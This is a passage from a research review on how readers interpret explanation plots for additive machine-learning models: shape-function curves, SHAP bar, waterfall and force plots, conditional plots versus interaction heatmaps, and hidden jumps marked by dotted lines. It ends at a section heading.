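where $n_i$ is the number of turning points on curve $i$, $L$ is the number of straight lines and $B$ is the number of bars. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ allow a straight line or a bar to take more or less effort than one chunk of a curve.

To estimate the weights, Abdul and colleagues timed 305 people as they studied one of 27 displays. The displays had 4, 8 or 12 features, with different shares of bent curves, and drew the linear features either as lines or as bars. The fitted equation, leaving out the terms for age and recall, was

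$$\log(\text{time}) = 0.385\,C - 0.073\,V + 0.071\,L + 0.049\,B + \dots$$

with $C$ for the number of bent curves and $V$ for their total number of chunks. The minus sign is awkward. It means that for a given number of curves, people spent *less* time on displays with more chunks, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

The likely reason is the choice of displays. Nearly all the curves had a similar number of chunks, about 3.4 each, which makes it hard to separate the effect of more bends from the effect of more curves. Abdul and colleagues used this regularity to merge the two terms into one, with a positive weight of 0.039 per chunk, but the positive part comes entirely from the number of curves. The calibration is therefore good evidence that people take longer to study more curves, but not that they take longer to study a wigglier curve.

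The published weights also seem to contain an error. Dividing a straight line's 0.071 by a chunk's 0.039 gives a weight of 1.8, which matches the paper. The same division gives a bar a weight of about 1.2, but the paper reports 0.686, which is roughly a bar's weight relative to a straight line. The published weights therefore make bars look less demanding relative to curves than the timings imply, and Abdul and colleagues used the calibrated measure to choose the mixture for their main study.

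Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, directly tested how bends in a curve affect the mental effort of reading it. They generated 1,120 curves by fitting three types of GAM to 20 real datasets and selected 144 that ranged from simple to very jagged. They removed the labels and standardised the axes so that the plots differed only in shape. Then 57 people rated the mental effort of reading the plots on a scale from 1 to 9, and each plot received at least 12 ratings.

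The number of peaks and troughs predicted the average ratings best. It explained 73% of the variance as a plain count and 86.4% on a logarithmic scale. The resulting formula for a curve with $k$ peaks and troughs is

$$\text{effort} = 1.724 + 1.377 \ln(1 + k)$$

The predicted rating rises by 0.56 when a curve goes from 1 turning point to 2, but by only 0.11 when it goes from 11 to 12. A curve with 4 turning points gets a rating of 3.9, and one with 50 gets 7.1.

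Kruschel and colleagues present this count as an improvement on visual chunks, which explained 85.7% on the logarithmic scale. The difference is small, and it is odd because, by COGAM's definition, a bent curve has exactly one more chunk than it has turning points, so the two plain counts should fit the ratings equally well. They explained 69% and 73%, so the software must have used different rules to detect chunks and turning points. It is safer to take both results as support for the idea that people find a line more difficult the more often it changes direction.

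The 86.4% figure is for averages, and individuals disagree with one another. When participants chose the more demanding of two plots, the formula matched 75% of their choices. Even the average ratings matched only 80%, so the formula is close to the best that any single score per plot could do.

Most importantly, the ratings measure how much effort people felt, not whether they read the curve correctly. Participants read values from plots before giving their ratings, and some of these tasks reversed the change question by asking which input would produce a given output, but Kruschel and colleagues used the tasks mainly as training. They mention a preliminary analysis in which more people misread the curves that the formula rates as harder. This result matters most for reading ability and deserves a proper test. One can't assume that this pattern holds across formats, because in the COGAM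 experiment the full set of curves took the longest to study but led to the smallest errors.

The formula also doesn't cover conditional plots, because every plot in the study had a single line. One could guess at a score by adding up the turning points of all the curves, but that would leave out the effort of choosing between curves. Neither measure covers interaction heatmaps. Abdul and colleagues write that a version for heatmaps would have to account for how people perceive areas and small differences in colour.

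### When the contribution is already on the page

To read a feature's contribution from a GAM curve, a reader first has to find the feature's current value. Other plots remove this step by showing only the contributions to one prediction. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared three such plots for a model of Boston house prices. A bar chart shows each feature's Shapley value as a bar. A waterfall plot places the same bars end to end, from the average prediction to the prediction for the house in question. A force plot joins them into one horizontal strip, with the contributions that raise the predicted price on one side and those that lower it on the other.

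In the first experiment, 267 people each used two of the three plots and answered nine questions per plot. The questions were about which features mattered most, which raised or lowered the price, and how much several features contributed in total. The percentages below are a typical participant's chances of answering correctly, calculated from the published regression.

| Plot | Most important features | Raises or lowers | Combined effect |
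|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

People did about equally well overall with the bar chart and the waterfall plot, although the waterfall plot was designed to show how contributions add up. They did worse with the force plot, mainly when it was the first plot they saw. In a second experiment with 279 new participants, Collaris and colleagues turned the waterfall plot upside down and moved the positive contributions in the force plot to the right, but neither change helped noticeably.

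Two difficult questions lowered the averages. One asked for the minimal set of features that would raise the price above a certain amount, and many people seem to have missed the word "minimal". If Collaris and colleagues had ignored that condition, 52% would have been right.

The other was a change question, which asked what happens to the predicted price if a certain feature increases. The correct answer was "You cannot tell", but 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall.

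The participants were wrong because predicting a change requires two heights on a feature's curve. A contribution gives only one, and they had no curve on which to look up the other. In the bike model, for example, the hour contributes +246 at 8 am on a working day. Someone who takes this to mean that later hours raise the prediction will expect more rentals at 10 am, but the prediction falls.

Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense, for example that more crime must mean cheaper houses. The question can't distinguish this from misunderstanding the bars, since both lead to the same wrong answer. The quiz format may also have contributed, because people tend to expect a question to have a definite answer. Whatever the cause, readers can score high on contribution questions without knowing what a contribution leaves out. A plotted curve shows the missing height, but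 this only helps readers who realise they need it.

The experiments also offer some evidence on whether people can judge their own understanding. Participants who found a plot more informative tended to give more correct answers, a link for which Hase and Bansal had found no evidence. This may be partly because one rating item asked whether the plot gave enough information to answer the questions, which is close to asking people how well they thought they had done. Participants who said they knew more about AI rated the plots as more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

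### Who gets past the entry test

Participants in the COGAM study and the study of peaks and troughs had to pass a test of chart reading, while Rosenberger and colleagues gave theirs a tutorial. The usual screening tool is the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test, a set of questions about standard charts. Abdul and colleagues added questions that required comparing several charts or changing several factors at once, and set a passing score of 80%. Of the 1,858 people who attempted the main study, 398 (21%) passed, as did 305 of 1,318 in the calibration study. Kruschel and colleagues used only the five questions on line charts but required a perfect score, which excluded 26 of their 83 recruits.

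The two pass rates are not comparable, because the tests and pass marks differed. COGAM's test was also unusually close to the task that followed. It included questions about the effects of changes, so it selected people who could already answer questions like the change questions in the main study. All three groups had passed the same test, so the comparison between curves and bars is fair for readers of that ability, but it doesn't show how the four-fifths who did not pass would have done. They might have made larger errors with every format, or they might have coped better with a few bars than with a page of curves, which would reverse the ranking.

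Abdul and colleagues conclude that most lay users are not qualified enough to interpret such explanations. Some participants may instead have failed because they rushed, since they worked online for $2.50 and the calibration survey took 30 to 40 minutes. But the researchers had accepted only experienced workers with good records, who had completed more than 5,000 tasks and had an approval rate above 97%. Even if half of those who failed were only rushing, about two in five of all who tried would still have lacked the skill.

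Collaris and colleagues required participants to have a bachelor's degree and asked them how often they make and analyse charts. Even with 546 people, the answers had no appreciable relation to correctness. Collaris and colleagues infer that their advice to prefer bar charts holds whatever a person's visual literacy. This inference goes too far, because the questions measured familiarity and confidence rather than skill. Someone who often works with charts may still read them badly, so skill has to be tested directly.

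In the study by Gkolemis and colleagues, 25 participants answered 54% of questions correctly with conditional plots and 34% with heatmaps. They also rated their own expertise, which ranged from novice to expert. Some of the wrong answers may therefore have come from people who would have struggled with a single curve.

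## Laboratory research on reading several lines and coloured grids

When a chart has more than one curve, a reader also has to pick the right one. Psychologists studied this with *interaction graphs* long before conditional feature plots existed. An interaction graph shows how two variables jointly affect an outcome. The horizontal axis shows one variable, the vertical axis shows the outcome, and each level of the second variable has its own line, labelled in a legend. The bike model's plot for the hour has the same layout, with one line for working days and one for days off.

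### One line for each level of a second variable

Shah and Carpenter (1995), in *Conceptual Limitations in Comprehending Line Graphs*, found that people interpreting interaction graphs understood how the outcome changes along the horizontal axis better than how it changes from one line to the next. The slope of a line shows the first relationship directly, but readers have to compare lines to infer the second.

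A plot with the hour along the axis and a separate line for each kind of day suits questions about how the model's output changes with the hour. The reader picks the line for the kind of day and follows it from one hour to another. It is harder to judge from this plot how much the kind of day matters, for example whether it makes more difference at 8 am or at noon.

Many beginners struggle even with the easier relationship. Ali and Peebles (2013), in *The Effect of Gestalt Laws of Perceptual Organization*, asked 42 psychology undergraduates to think aloud while interpreting six graphs each. Half saw line graphs and half saw bar graphs of the same data. Each graph contained only four values, two per line. An interpretation counted as wrong if the student said something false or left out a variable and didn't correct it. Of the students with line graphs, 62% got at least three of the six wrong,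 compared with 24% of those with bar graphs.

Ali and Peebles attribute this to how the eye groups shapes. A line joins its points into a single object, and its colour links it to the legend, but no similar cue links the ends of the line to the labels below. Students often matched the line to the legend but not to those labels. For instance, they said that response times rose for words and fell for pictures, without saying which two tasks they were comparing. They left out the variable on the horizontal axis in 17% of line-graph trials and the legend variable in 9%. With bar graphs, the figures were 7% and 8%.

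This finding is compatible with Shah and Carpenter's results, though it seems to contradict them. A student who says "rising for words" has seen the change along the horizontal axis but failed to connect it with the variable on that axis.

Ali and Peebles then tried to improve the line graph in two ways. One version added dashed lines from the data points down to the axis. The other gave the end points of the lines the same colours as patches above the labels on the horizontal axis. Each new design went to 20 students, and another 20 saw ordinary line graphs.

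| Design compared with ordinary lines | At least half wrong, ordinary lines | At least half wrong, other design |
|---|---|---|
| Bars | 62% | 24% |
| Lines with dashed drop lines | 60% | 40% |
| Lines with matching colours | 55% | 15% |

The improvement from the dashed lines could have been due to chance, and some students found them confusing. The matching colours helped students do as well with line graphs as with bar graphs.

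The 62% failure rate is not a good guide to how often people would misread conditional plots, because the students had no specific question to answer and Ali and Peebles counted true but incomplete descriptions as errors. A question about moving from 8 am to 10 am gives both values of the horizontal variable, so a reader can hardly overlook it. Readers are more likely to overlook the variable in the legend. If a question mentions in passing that it is Saturday, the reader has to realise that the day determines which curve to use. Labels beside the curves might help. Ali and Peebles cite an unpublished 1983 experiment in which people understood line graphs faster when position or colour linked the labels to the lines than when the labels were in a separate legend or caption.

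Whether bars work better than lines depends on the purpose and the reader's experience. In *Bars and lines*, viewers tended to describe bar graphs as comparisons of separate values and line graphs as trends. Matthews (2024), in *Statistical Effects Are More Readily Seen in Line Graphs*, reports that 58 introductory psychology students were better at distinguishing significant from non-significant effects with lines than with bars. *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs* repeated the comparison with 42 academics who specialise in cognitive psychology or cognitive science, and they did equally well with both formats.

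That experience could mislead them on a conditional plot. In an interaction graph, the height is the outcome, so the gap between two lines is the effect of the second variable. On the bike model's plot for the hour, the gap at 8 am is 368 rentals, but the prediction wouldn't necessarily rise by 368 if a day off became a working day. The height is only the hour's contribution, and the working-day feature's own contribution would change too. If we shift the hour's two curves in opposite directions and offset this in the working-day feature's plot, as in the earlier example, the gap grows to 438 rentals but every prediction stays the same. It would be easy to test whether readers trained on interaction graphs misread this gap.

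### How many variables people can combine

An interaction graph with two lines involves two variables besides the outcome. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford and colleagues (2005) tested how many more variables people can handle. Their participants were 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with this kind of data. For each problem, participants saw a set of bars and completed a verbal description of the interaction. In a simple problem, they might decide whether people's preference for fresh over frozen cake is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. Each additional variable changes how that difference depends on the others.

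Problems with more variables normally have more bars, which could make them harder even if the reasoning were not. Halford and colleagues therefore compared a four-way interaction with two three-way interactions that together had as many bars and about as many words. People were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance with five-way interactions. The researchers concluded that people can process about four variables at most. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) adds that confidence fell along with performance, so participants noticed they were struggling.

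If these limits applied directly to CALMs, people could manage four curves, would struggle with eight and would be unable to read sixteen. Each split in a feature's tree can bring in one more feature, so at the default depth of two, a plot can have four curves and express an interaction of three features. In the bike model, for example, the hour has a separate curve for working days in the second year. With three splits in a row, a plot can have eight curves and express a four-way interaction. With four splits, it can have sixteen curves and express a five-way interaction, the level at which Halford's participants failed.

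But Halford and colleagues deliberately chose problems that people can't easily break into smaller parts, and picking a curve is easy to break up. The reader checks whether it is a working day, then whether it is the second year, and then perhaps a third condition. Each check rules out some curves, and once one is left, the reader can forget the conditions and read it like a GAM curve. Eight curves take at most three checks. If a reader gets each check right 95% of the time, they will find the right curve about 90% of the time with two checks and 86% with three. These figures are only an illustration, but they suggest that choosing among eight curves could be much easier than understanding a four-way interaction.

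The limit on variables matters more for questions that compare curves. For example, a reader has to keep the hour, the kind of day and the year in mind together to say whether the difference between working days and days off grew more in the morning than in the evening from the first year to the second. People are likely to ask such questions when they want to understand a model rather than look up one of its numbers.

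The number of variables is also no reason to prefer a CALM to a GA2M. A GA2M's grids show at most two-way interactions, so by Halford's measure each grid is simpler than a conditional plot with four curves. A GA2M is hard to read because the reader has to add many simple parts together, which Halford's experiment didn't test.

The difficulty of reading a conditional plot also depends on the slopes of its curves and on its layout. Carpenter and Shah (1998) found that additional lines made people much slower to interpret a graph if the lines had different slopes, but only slightly slower if they were parallel. If splitting the hour's curves by year mainly moves them up or down, four curves may take only slightly longer to read than two. Gkolemis and colleagues draw the four curves in two panels, one for each kind of day, and the eight curves in four panels with two curves each. Readers therefore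 never have to pick one line out of eight in the same panel, but to compare curves in different panels, they have to remember one while looking at another.

### Heights and colours

The other difference between the formats is that the conditional plot shows amounts as heights and the heatmap shows them as colours. Designers who prefer heights usually cite the experiments in *Graphical Perception* (1984) by Cleveland and McGill. Participants saw two marked quantities in a chart and judged what percentage the smaller was of the larger. Judgements of position along a common scale were 1.4 to 2.5 times as accurate as judgements of length, and almost twice as accurate as judgements of angle. In *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception* (2010), Heer and Bostock repeated the experiments with online participants and found much the same order of accuracy.

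Neither study had people judge amounts from colour, although the results are often taken to show that people read heights more accurately than colours. Cleveland and McGill ranked shading and colour saturation last on theoretical grounds. Their task also differs from reading a feature plot, where the reader uses a numbered axis to find an amount in rentals rather than a ratio.

There are still good reasons to expect heights to work better than colours here. A person reads a height by looking across to the axis and judging how far the point lies between two marks. Reading a colour takes more steps, because they have to remember it, find the same shade in the legend and then read the legend's scale. Colours also look different depending on what surrounds them. In *Color Sequences for Univariate Maps*, Ware (1988) had people read values from coloured maps using a key and found that this contrast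 effect can be a major source of error. Every cell in an interaction heatmap has coloured neighbours, so two cells with the same amount can look different.

Colour works better than height for some tasks. *Task-Driven Evaluation of Aggregation in Time Series Visualization* (Albers, Correll and Gleicher, 2014) compared eight chart designs on six tasks, with some designs showing values as heights and others as colours. Heights were better for finding extreme values, such as the month with the highest peak, while colours were better for comparing averages over whole stretches of data. People can take in the overall shade of a patch at once, but averaging a jagged line by eye is difficult. A heatmap may therefore be a good way to find the part of the day when an interaction matters most. Questions about contributions and changes concern individual values, for which heights work better.

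*Comparing the Efficacy of Static and Dynamic Graph Types* (Hood, Graber and Brase, 2020) comes closer to the contrast between a conditional plot and a heatmap. After a short tutorial on interactions, 128 undergraduates saw 48 graphs of three continuous variables and chose one of four descriptions of the relationship in each. The scatterplots showed the outcome as height and the second variable as the colour of the points. The contour plots showed the outcome as colour and put the other two variables on the axes, as in an interaction heatmap. The other two formats were three-dimensional. The table gives a typical student's chances of a correct answer, calculated from the published regression. Guessing would give 25%.

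| Relationship in the data | Outcome as height | Outcome as colour |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effects only | 59% | 54% |
| Interaction only | 31% | 27% |
| Separate effects and an interaction | 33% | 27% |
| No relationship | 63% | 68% |

Hood and colleagues expected the contour plot to be the worst of the four formats, but they found no significant difference between it and the scatterplot. This is weak evidence that colour does no harm. When the data contained an interaction, students were barely better than chance with either format, so a difference between the two would have been hard to detect. The scatterplot also used colour for its second variable, and it showed points instead of lines. Most importantly, students had to name the type of relationship, and someone can recognise an interaction without being able to say how many rentals it adds.

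The students in the experiment usually failed to recognise an interaction, even though they had just had a tutorial and the definitions were still on display during the test. Someone who reads a conditional plot correctly may likewise not realise that the two curves show an interaction.

The choice between heights and colours is also partly separate from the choice between a CALM and a GA2M. The working-day feature has only two values, so its grid with the hour has only two rows. Adding each row to the hour's own curve would give two lines that look much like a conditional plot. This grid would then not need colour, though the other six grids would remain. A comparison between conditional plots and heatmaps therefore tests both a way of drawing and a type of model.

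### One change question, step by step

For the move from 8 to 10 am on a working day, a reader needs two readings from the two-curve plot, or sixteen from the GA2M's curve and grids. With the GA2M, the reader also has to find the cells that match the current values of seven other features and add up eight differences, one from the hour's own curve and one from each grid.

| Operation | Conditional plot | GA2M |
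|---|---|---|
| Choices that depend on other features | 1 | 7 |
| Heights to read | 2 | 2 |
| Colours to convert to numbers | 0 | 14 |
| Subtractions | 1 | 8 |
| Additions | 0 | 7 |

A curve may also allow a shortcut. *Flexibility in data interpretation* points out that people can see the difference between two plotted values as a single vertical distance, without reading each value. For example, a reader can see at once that the working-day curve drops steeply after 8 am. A reader can also see at a glance which of two grid cells is higher, but can't see the sum of eight differences anywhere.

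With a simple model of reading errors, we can estimate how much these extra steps matter. Suppose every height reading has a typical error of $\sigma$ rentals, every colour reading has a typical error of $c\sigma$, and the errors are independent. The typical error of the answer is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{2} \quad \text{for the conditional plot, and} \quad \sigma\sqrt{2 + 2kc^2} \quad \text{for the GA2M}$$

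where $k$ is the number of grids. The GA2M's error is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + kc^2}$. With seven grids and colours that are as easy to read as heights ($c = 1$), the factor is 2.8, so the number of readings is enough to put the GA2M at a disadvantage. If each colour reading is off by twice as many rentals as a height reading, the factor is 5.4.

The factor could also be much smaller, because a grid often covers a narrower range of amounts than the main curve. Suppose people misread heights by 2% of the axis and colours by 5% of the legend, but each legend covers only a fifth of the range of the axis. Then $c$ is 0.5 and the factor is about 1.7. So the size of the conditional plot's advantage depends on both the model being shown and how well people read colours.

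This calculation covers only imprecise reading. Someone who picks the wrong curve on the two-curve plot would answer +134 instead of −353, an error of 487 rentals, however carefully they read it. Wrong answers from conditional plots should therefore cluster around the correct values for the other curves. With the GA2M, wrong answers should be more scattered, apart from a cluster from people who read the hour's own curve and ignored the grids. If this is right, the conditional plot could produce more correct answers and still lead to some of the largest errors.

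Judging by the steps involved, readers should also do especially badly with the GA2M when the question is reversed and asks how many hours it takes for the prediction to fall by a given amount. On a curve, the reader marks the lower height and follows the line until it gets there. With the GA2M, the reader has to try one hour after another, taking a new reading from the curve and all seven grids each time. If the answer is three hours, this takes 32 readings, including the eight for the starting hour.

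The results from Gkolemis and colleagues fit this last prediction. Their overall scores of 54% for the conditional plot and 34% for the heatmaps come from two questions, which all 25 participants answered with each format. On the backwards question, about a fall of 50 rentals, 40% were correct with the conditional plot and 12% with the heatmaps, a difference of 28 percentage points. On the other question, which took fewer steps, the figures were 68% and 56%, a difference of 12 points, or only three correct answers. Everyone also saw the conditional plots first, after warm-up questions that had no equivalent for the heatmaps, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison.

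In that study, the 13 participants who rated themselves advanced or expert also did better with conditional plots, answering correctly 65% of the time, compared with 31% with heatmaps. In the research on bars and lines, by contrast, experienced readers did equally well with both formats. This is probably because a bar graph and a line graph of the same four values require the same number of readings, so a reader only has to learn the format, whereas experience doesn't reduce the number of grids in a GA2M. But 13 people answering two questions can't establish this, and they rated their own expertise.

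The other predictions remain untested on model explanations. Gkolemis and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and published only the share of correct answers, so their results don't show whether people chose the wrong curve, skipped the grids or misjudged a colour. Asking people to type in a number would help distinguish these mistakes. The study also didn't separate the effect of colour from that of having to add many terms. Researchers could separate them by printing the amounts in the grid cells. If readers then did as well as with conditional plots, colour would be the cause, and showing a cell's value when the user points at it would largely solve the problem. If they still did worse, the cause would more likely be the number of terms. Comparing plots with two, four and eight curves would show whether mistakes in choosing a curve increase as slowly as the number of checks suggests.

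## How readers handle jumps in plotted curves

A prediction can change suddenly at one value of a feature, and a plot can show this in two ways. A *visible jump* is a break or sharp step in the feature's own curve. Readers can correctly calculate the change in the prediction by subtracting the curve's height on one side from its height on the other. A *hidden jump* is marked only by a dotted line and an arrow, and the same subtraction gives a wrong answer.

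A conditional plot can contain both steps and dotted lines. Gkolemis and colleagues fit a CALM's curves with small decision trees, which produce stepped curves, and then add the dotted lines.

No study so far has isolated the errors that hidden jumps cause. Gkolemis and colleagues write that many curves and dotted lines make a plot harder to read, but they report no measurement of this, and the work they cite, COGAM, used charts without hidden jumps. The instructions in their own experiment explained the dotted lines, but they don't report separate scores for questions that cross one. The 25 participants each answered five warm-up questions about an artificial model, and 104 of the 125 answers (83.2%) were correct. The 21 errors may have been spread across the questions, or 21 participants may have missed the same question about a dotted line.

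### "Larger than the curve shows"

In the instructions to participants, an up arrow means the actual change is "larger than the curve shows", and a down arrow means it is smaller. If the curve falls by 0.4 and the hidden jump is +0.3, the actual change is −0.1. That is larger than −0.4 as a signed number, but most people would call it a smaller fall.

| Curve shows | Hidden jump | True change | Instruction | In everyday terms |
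|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.7 | larger | a bigger rise |
| −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 | larger | a smaller fall |
| +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 | smaller | a smaller rise |
| −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.7 | smaller | a bigger fall |

The instruction matches everyday language only when the curve rises. The paper's main text uses an inequality, $\Delta\hat{y} > \Delta f_i$, which avoids this problem, but participants saw the version in words.

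Someone who ignores the line in the second row answers −0.4, which is off by 0.3. Someone who notices it but takes "larger" to mean a bigger fall answers −0.7, which is off by 0.6, so trying to follow the instruction can lead to twice the error of ignoring the line.

Moving left causes another sign error, because the arrows describe moves from left to right. The proofs also cover only increases in the feature. If the hour goes from 7 am back to 6 am, the bike model's hidden jump changes from between +36 and +334 rentals to between −334 and −36. The arrow still points up, and the instruction doesn't include reversing it. So a reader who correctly takes "larger" to refer to signed numbers will be wrong on every move to the left across an up or down arrow. It would be clearer to print the amount and tell readers to add it when moving right and subtract it when moving left.

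Readers may also treat a range as a single number. Someone who takes the midpoint of the range from 36 to 334 will add 185 rentals and can be wrong by up to 149. The wording for the double arrow may add to the confusion, because the paper's main text says the direction "depends" while the instructions call the actual change "uncertain". A reader who takes "uncertain" to mean random error has no reason to look up the other features, which would give the exact amount.

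### How well people detect visible jumps

The best experimental evidence on visible jumps comes from economics. When a benefit goes only to people at or above a threshold, such as a scholarship for everyone who scores at least 80 on a test, economists plot an outcome against the score and look for a jump at the threshold. The plot is called a *regression discontinuity* graph. *Visual Inference and Graphical Representation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Korting, Lieberman and colleagues, 2023) measured how accurately people detect such jumps in graphs modelled on data from 11 published papers.

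The main participants were students, university staff and local residents recruited through Cornell University. After a video tutorial and some practice, each person judged 11 graphs, two of which had no jump. Each dot in these graphs is an average over a small range of the horizontal variable, called a bin. Korting and colleagues varied the width and spacing of the bins, the vertical scale, and whether the graphs included fitted curves or a vertical line at the threshold. Up to 88 people saw each version.

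People reported a jump in about 5% of the graphs that had none when the bins were narrow, and in 20–25% when the bins were wide. They also missed fewer real jumps with wide bins, though this advantage shrank as the jumps grew. The effect of fitted curves was inconsistent, since with narrow bins they produced a false-jump rate of 17.5% in one round of the experiment and 5.2% in another. The spacing, the scale and the vertical line made little difference.

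Korting and colleagues also tested 143 researchers in economics and related fields. With narrow bins, the experts reported false jumps slightly more often than the other participants (about 8%) and missed slightly fewer small real jumps. A standard statistical procedure detected medium-sized jumps 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the experts did, but it also produced somewhat more false alarms. The experts were weaker at judging the size of a jump, and a simple statistical estimate was more accurate than theirs for all 11 data sources.

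These error rates don't apply to shape functions, because people reading a regression discontinuity graph have to detect a jump among scattered dots, while a shape function draws the step as a clean line. The result for the vertical line also doesn't show that people would ignore a dotted line on a conditional plot. Korting and colleagues asked about one known point, so participants knew where to look without the line.

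People trained on economists' regression discontinuity graphs may be in the habit of looking for a break in the curve at a vertical line. On those graphs, no break means no jump. A conditional plot instead marks a jump with a dotted line crossing an unbroken curve, so these readers might conclude that nothing happens there, though nobody has tested this.

The experts also misjudged what helps other readers. Most expected non-experts to do best with narrow bins and fitted curves at every size of jump, but people missed fewer large jumps with wide bins. This is a reason to test the dotted lines on readers instead of relying on designers' expectations.

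### Where a sudden step comes from

Even when people read the size of a step correctly, they may not know why it is there. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, fitted several kinds of GAM to records of intensive-care patients to predict who would die. One feature measured how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. On its curve, the risk dropped sharply at 332. Hospitals usually don't take this measurement for healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, which was 332, so the model learned that patients with exactly this value tended to survive.

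More elaborate ways of filling in missing values can also cause spikes. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) proposes exposing these spikes by plotting one curve for the measured values and another for the filled-in ones. If the two curves differ, the reader can see where the spike came from. This is much like a conditional plot with "measured" and "not measured" as its regions.

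Other steps may come from medical treatment. In the same intensive-care data, the risk dipped near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute these dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively once their blood pressure reaches certain thresholds, so patients just above a threshold do better than those just below it.

A later test in the same paper casts doubt on this. Chang and colleagues replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones generated from a smooth curve, and the tree-based GAMs still learned a drop at 175 and an abrupt jump at 225. They conclude that the fitting method can impose its own shape on the curve, but they still credit tree-based models with detecting treatment effects. The explanation may still be right, but the steps alone are weak evidence for it.

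Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, go further in checking such explanations. They test each step by replacing it with a straight line and comparing how well the two versions fit the recorded outcomes:

$$T = \ell(f) - \ell(\tilde{f})$$

Here $f$ is the learned curve, $\tilde{f}$ is the same curve with the step straightened, and $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, a measure of fit. A positive $T$ favours the step. Refitting the model on resampled data shows how much $T$ varies, which helps identify steps that are based on only a few patients.

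The test can show that a step fits the data better than a slope, but not what caused the step. Lengerich and colleagues looked for the cause in treatment records. In recent intensive-care data, the risk of death is highest at moderately raised levels of creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, and falls sharply at very high levels. The use of a continuous form of dialysis rises sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6 mg/dL. The curve and the treatment records together are much stronger evidence that treatment explains the drop in risk than the curve alone, though Lengerich and colleagues say that establishing the cause would take prospective studies.

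In all these cases, the people interpreting the curves were researchers who knew the data and could investigate further. They didn't test whether a doctor who saw only the curve would reach the same explanation.

### Smoothing steps by hand

Some users have changed the curves instead. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for editing shape functions on screen. Two physicians on the research team used it to help correct models of sepsis and pneumonia.

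In the sepsis model, the predicted risk for children peaked at a body temperature of about 96°F. The physician knew of no reason why 96°F should be more dangerous than 95°F and removed the peak. In the pneumonia model, the predicted chance of dying rose by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87. The team replaced the step with a gradual rise from 81 to 87 because they worried that patients just below the step would miss care they needed.

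The predicted risk of sepsis also rose suddenly at very high blood pressures, where the readings were probably errors. The team didn't smooth this step because they preferred a false alarm to a missed case. Their edits therefore depended on the consequences of a wrong prediction as well as on whether a step was medically plausible.

Wang and colleagues also watched seven data scientists edit a model of loan repayment. The model's curve for debt-to-income ratio rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Five of the seven thought the initial rise made sense, since people with almost no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five removed it anyway, one of them saying the model shouldn't "punish people with no debt". Another said they would first ask finance experts, and another kept the rise but smoothed out small bumps that they attributed to overfitting. People can agree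 on what a curve shows and still edit it differently, so their edits are poor evidence of whether they read it correctly.

Hidden jumps would make editing riskier. In a GAM, changing a curve changes the predictions by exactly the amount the user sees. In a CALM, a visible step and a hidden jump can cancel out. If the curve drops by 0.3 at a dotted line and the hidden jump there is +0.3, the prediction doesn't jump. A physician who smoothed the visible drop would create a jump of +0.3 in the predictions, even though the curve would look safer. To remove a hidden jump, the user would have to edit the curves of the features that switch, which are on other plots.

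### An experiment on hidden jumps

A direct test would ask matched questions that do and do not cross a dotted line. The size of the change has to stay the same, but a hidden jump makes the change on the curve differ from the change in the prediction. One comparison question can't match both, so the experiment needs two:

| Question | Change on the curve | Hidden jump | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
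| Crosses a dotted line | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| No line, same change on the curve | −0.4 | none | −0.4 |
| No line, same correct answer | −0.1 | none | −0.1 |
| Visible jump of +0.3 | −0.1 | none | −0.1 |

The last row would show whether hiding the jump causes errors, or whether people struggle with any sudden change. As with the toy model, researchers can sometimes plot the same predictions with the jump drawn as either a dotted line or a break in the curve. Participants could then answer the same question about the same model from two different plots.

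The plot would have to show the size of the jump next to the line, since readers can't work out a numerical answer from an arrow alone. If participants typed their answers, the common mistakes on the first question would be easy to tell apart. An answer of −0.4 would mean the person ignored the line, and −0.7 would mean they got the sign of the jump wrong. Some questions should also have rising curves, down arrows and moves to the left, because a person who misunderstands "larger" still gets the right answer when the curve rises and the arrow points up.

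When a jump's size is given as a range, participants could give the lowest and highest possible change. If the curve falls by 0.4 and the jump is between 0.2 and 0.6, the prediction could change by anything from −0.2 to +0.2. Someone who uses the jump's midpoint, 0.4, would answer that the prediction doesn't change.

The experiment would need more people than the 25 who tested the conditional plots. Suppose 30% of participants answer correctly without a line but incorrectly on the matching question with a line, and 10% do the reverse. With one pair of questions per person, the experiment would need about 76 people for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Asking each person several pairs would reduce that number.

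Half the participants could get the original instructions and half a version that explains when to add the jump and when to subtract it. If the new wording removed most answers of −0.7, the instructions would be at fault. If many people still answered −0.4, the dotted line would be too easy to overlook, and it would be better to draw the jump on the curve wherever the model allows it.

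## Interviews and observed sessions with users

An experiment on hidden jumps would have to infer people's mistakes from their answers, but researchers can also watch people use a plot and ask them to explain what they see. Nobody in the studies below used a conditional feature plot, but across the studies participants saw the most similar displays: single curves, curves for a subset of the data, and interaction heatmaps. They quickly became comfortable with curves and used them to work out the effects of changes. They had much more trouble with displays of interactions, and some were happy with charts they had misunderstood.

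### Lay readers with curves and heatmaps

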